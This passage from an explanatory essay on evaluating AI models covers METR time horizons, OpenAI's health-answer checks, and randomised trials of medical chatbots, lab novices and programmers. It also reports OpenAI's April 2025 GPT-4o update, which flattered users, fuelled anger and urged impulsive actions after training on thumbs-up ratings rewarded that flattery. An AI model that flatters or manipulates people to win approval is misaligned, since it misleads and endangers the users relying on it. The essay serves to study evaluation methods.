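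This gives the chart a meaningful unit, but only for METR's tasks. Lewis anticipates this point and replies that such a scale measures how well models do on the questions, not the broader skill behind them. That seems right, so claims about the speed of progress have to include the measure used. Others can check the claim that horizons on METR's tasks double every 3.6 months, but they can't check "AI is improving twice as fast" without knowing what was measured. For a threshold like Anthropic's, the company would need to fix the index, its benchmarks and the statistical model in advance. Otherwise, adding a few benchmarks that separate the newest models more sharply could change whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

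## Evidence from deployed models and from trials with users

Time horizons and composite indexes measure how models perform when working alone on tasks chosen in advance. Users bring their own tasks, leave out details the model needs, and decide what to do with the answer, so a good score before release may not predict how well a model serves them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update within days of releasing it.

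### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

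The update had gone through OpenAI's usual review. Automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and no automated evaluation in the review measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluations and A/B test than to the testers' vague concerns, and released the update.

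The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn them will tend to do well, even if it earns them through flattery. Votes on Arena have a similar weakness.

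OpenAI now gives expert impressions more weight. It has promised to block a launch over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the review and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

One correct hunch doesn't show that testers' hunches are reliable. Suppose OpenAI reviews 20 updates, two of them harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about both and about six harmless ones. Blocking all eight would hold back three harmless updates for every harmful one. That may be justified with 500 million users, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers raise false alarms.

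An impression of a model is probably most useful as a reason to run a new test. If a model feels too agreeable, staff can put the same questions to it as two users with opposite opinions, and count how often it agrees with both. Running this test on the old and new versions would give two rates to compare.

### Three checks on ChatGPT's health answers

In June 2026, OpenAI described several methods it uses to track ChatGPT's health answers across model versions. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. The first method is rubric scoring on a set of evaluations that includes HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May to free and paying users, scored far better than GPT-5.3 Instant from March and about as well as OpenAI's leading models.

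Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from older and newer models. The panel reviewed 3,500 answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and help with a health decision. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. It also found fewer failures in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for information that the answer depended on.

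The third method covers real conversations. Automated monitors flag possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health answers, and the share of answers with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months.

Farrow and colleagues showed, by planting errors, that rubrics miss mistakes their writers did not foresee. Physicians on a panel can notice such mistakes, but they see few answers. If the 3,500 answers came in equal numbers from the physicians, GPT-5.5 Instant and at least two older models, each source supplied no more than 875. A dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would then have about a 40% chance of not appearing among a model's answers. If 230 million people each asked one question a week, the same error would reach 230,000 of them each week. OpenAI doesn't state whether the panel knew which answers came from a model.

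Monitors see enough answers to catch rare errors, but only errors of a kind they recognise. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms and catches 80% of the factual errors in an old model's answers, but only 40% in a new model's, because the new errors are subtler. If flags fall to 29% of their former level, errors have fallen to

29% × 80 / 40 = 58% of their former level

so the real improvement is 42% and not 71%. Flags can also become rarer because the model gives vaguer answers or because people ask easier questions. An answer that fails to ask a child's age may contain no false statement to flag. OpenAI publishes neither the monitors' accuracy nor the starting rate, and a fall from 10% to 2.9% would matter far more than one from 0.1% to 0.029%.

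All three methods lead to the same conclusion, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. But OpenAI ran all of them, chose the conversations and decided what to publish. The methods may also miss the same problems. OpenAI's network of physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and their feedback becomes the criteria for measuring and improving the models. If most of the physicians overlook something, a model can learn to overlook it without scoring lower.

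Outsiders can repeat the rubric scoring but cannot inspect private conversations. OpenAI could let independent clinicians grade a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers under a confidentiality agreement. The clinicians could use separate samples for each model version to estimate how many errors the monitors miss and correct the 71% figure.

### Medical chatbots alone and with the public

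A randomised trial can measure what people do after reading an answer, which none of these checks does. Researchers randomly choose who uses a model, so the groups are alike on average and a clear difference in their results is probably due to the model.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each case, they agreed on the best response on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case's symptoms.

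Each participant read one or two cases, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had a chatbot to consult, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the full cases directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The trial detected no difference between these users and the control group in choosing the best response, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control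 group would have done so.

The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentions one in conversation with a participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also reacted inconsistently to small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

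The second loss came at the end, when participants gave their final answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of the final answers included one, so at most about half of the correct suggestions reached the final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

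Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. They also used a language model to simulate patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and had difficulty with different cases than real people did.

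The participants received £2.25 to act out a written case. Someone who is really ill can answer questions about symptoms that a written case leaves out and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better too.

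### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with practical laboratory work. Models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that mimic the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

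Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but the trial could not rule out a sizeable benefit from using models. The researchers had expected about 40% of people with models and 19% of those without to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

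Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to a language model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

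### Why a capable model can help so little

Test questions usually contain everything needed for the answer, because an expert wrote them. A patient doesn't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor asks about them. The user must also recognise good advice. In the biology trial, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task, which a trained biologist might have noticed. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

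Some skills are also hard to learn from written advice. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The heaviest users of the models were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Participants had only four hours of training in using a model, and 40% of those with access to one never uploaded an image for it to examine.

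In the medical trial, a correct suggestion came up in 69% of conversations, and people kept at most half of those suggestions, so they kept a correct one in roughly 34% of conversations at most. If the models had done as well in conversation as they did alone, the 69% would have been 95%, and at the same rate people would have kept a correct suggestion in about 47% of conversations. That only equals the estimate for people without a chatbot, so a better model would have to help people recognise the right suggestion as well as make it more often.

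Even users with professional knowledge can fail to get the full benefit of a language model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Newer models may lose less performance in conversation with users. OpenAI's physician panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than older models to ask for missing information, which was one of the main problems in the medical trial. But the panel graded only the model's responses, so a new trial would be needed to show whether people now give the model the information and act on its answer.

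### METR's trials with programmers and researchers

Trials of skilled workers have a different problem, because many no longer want to work without AI. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI tools were allowed. METR (2026) described a follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, in which AI was again randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results were compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable.

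Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. Suppose a programmer has one such task and another that takes nine hours with AI and ten without. If only the second enters the trial, AI appears to save 10% of the time. Over both tasks, it saves 19 hours out of 30, or 63%.

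Other programmers declined to take part. METR attributes this mainly to higher expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The measured times also became less meaningful, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was working. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than the trial indicated, but cannot say by how much.

A pilot from November 2026 avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could withhold the ones best suited to AI. Everyone also had a model, and chance decided whether it was Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached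 in eight, which is a speed-up of

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This compares two models with each other but not with working without AI. It also covers only one task, where participants can check any suggestion by timing the script. Patients and laboratory novices had no such quick check, so the result may not apply to problems like theirs.

A speed-up can also look large when the results differ only slightly. Suppose the Opus group had cut its script's running time from 60 minutes to 21 after 4.4 hours of work, and to 20 after eight hours. If the Fable group reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, the speed-up would be 1.8, although the two scripts' running times differed by only a minute at that point. Reporting the running times at several points alongside the speed-up would show how much the results differed.

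### What trials cost in time

Participants in the biology trial attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours across all participants. The medical trial was much cheaper, with participants' pay coming to about £3,000. It collected 2,400 responses in under eight weeks in the autumn of 2024, but the paper did not appear until February 2026, nine months after the researchers submitted it to the journal.

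Models change considerably between the end of a trial and its publication. METR's older and slower estimate is that time horizons double every 196 days. Even at that rate, they would have grown more than fivefold between the end of the medical trial and its publication, and nearly doubled in the six months between the end of the biology trial and its paper. Even METR's short pilot was published after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

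Researchers can add new models while a trial is running, as Hong and colleagues did. Their participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. This kept the models in the trial closer to those available outside it, but the result covers a changing mix of models, so readers cannot work out from the totals how much GPT-5 helps a novice.

Reusing a trial's materials would save more time. The ten medical cases already have agreed answers, so a team could give them to new participants with a current model and have results within a couple of months. The team would also need a new control group, since people's usual sources of advice change. Measuring intermediate steps, as in the biology trial, helps when few people finish, because it gives some information about every participant. A small pilot can show beforehand whether the task is too hard, although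 Hong and colleagues ran one and still greatly overestimated how many people would succeed.
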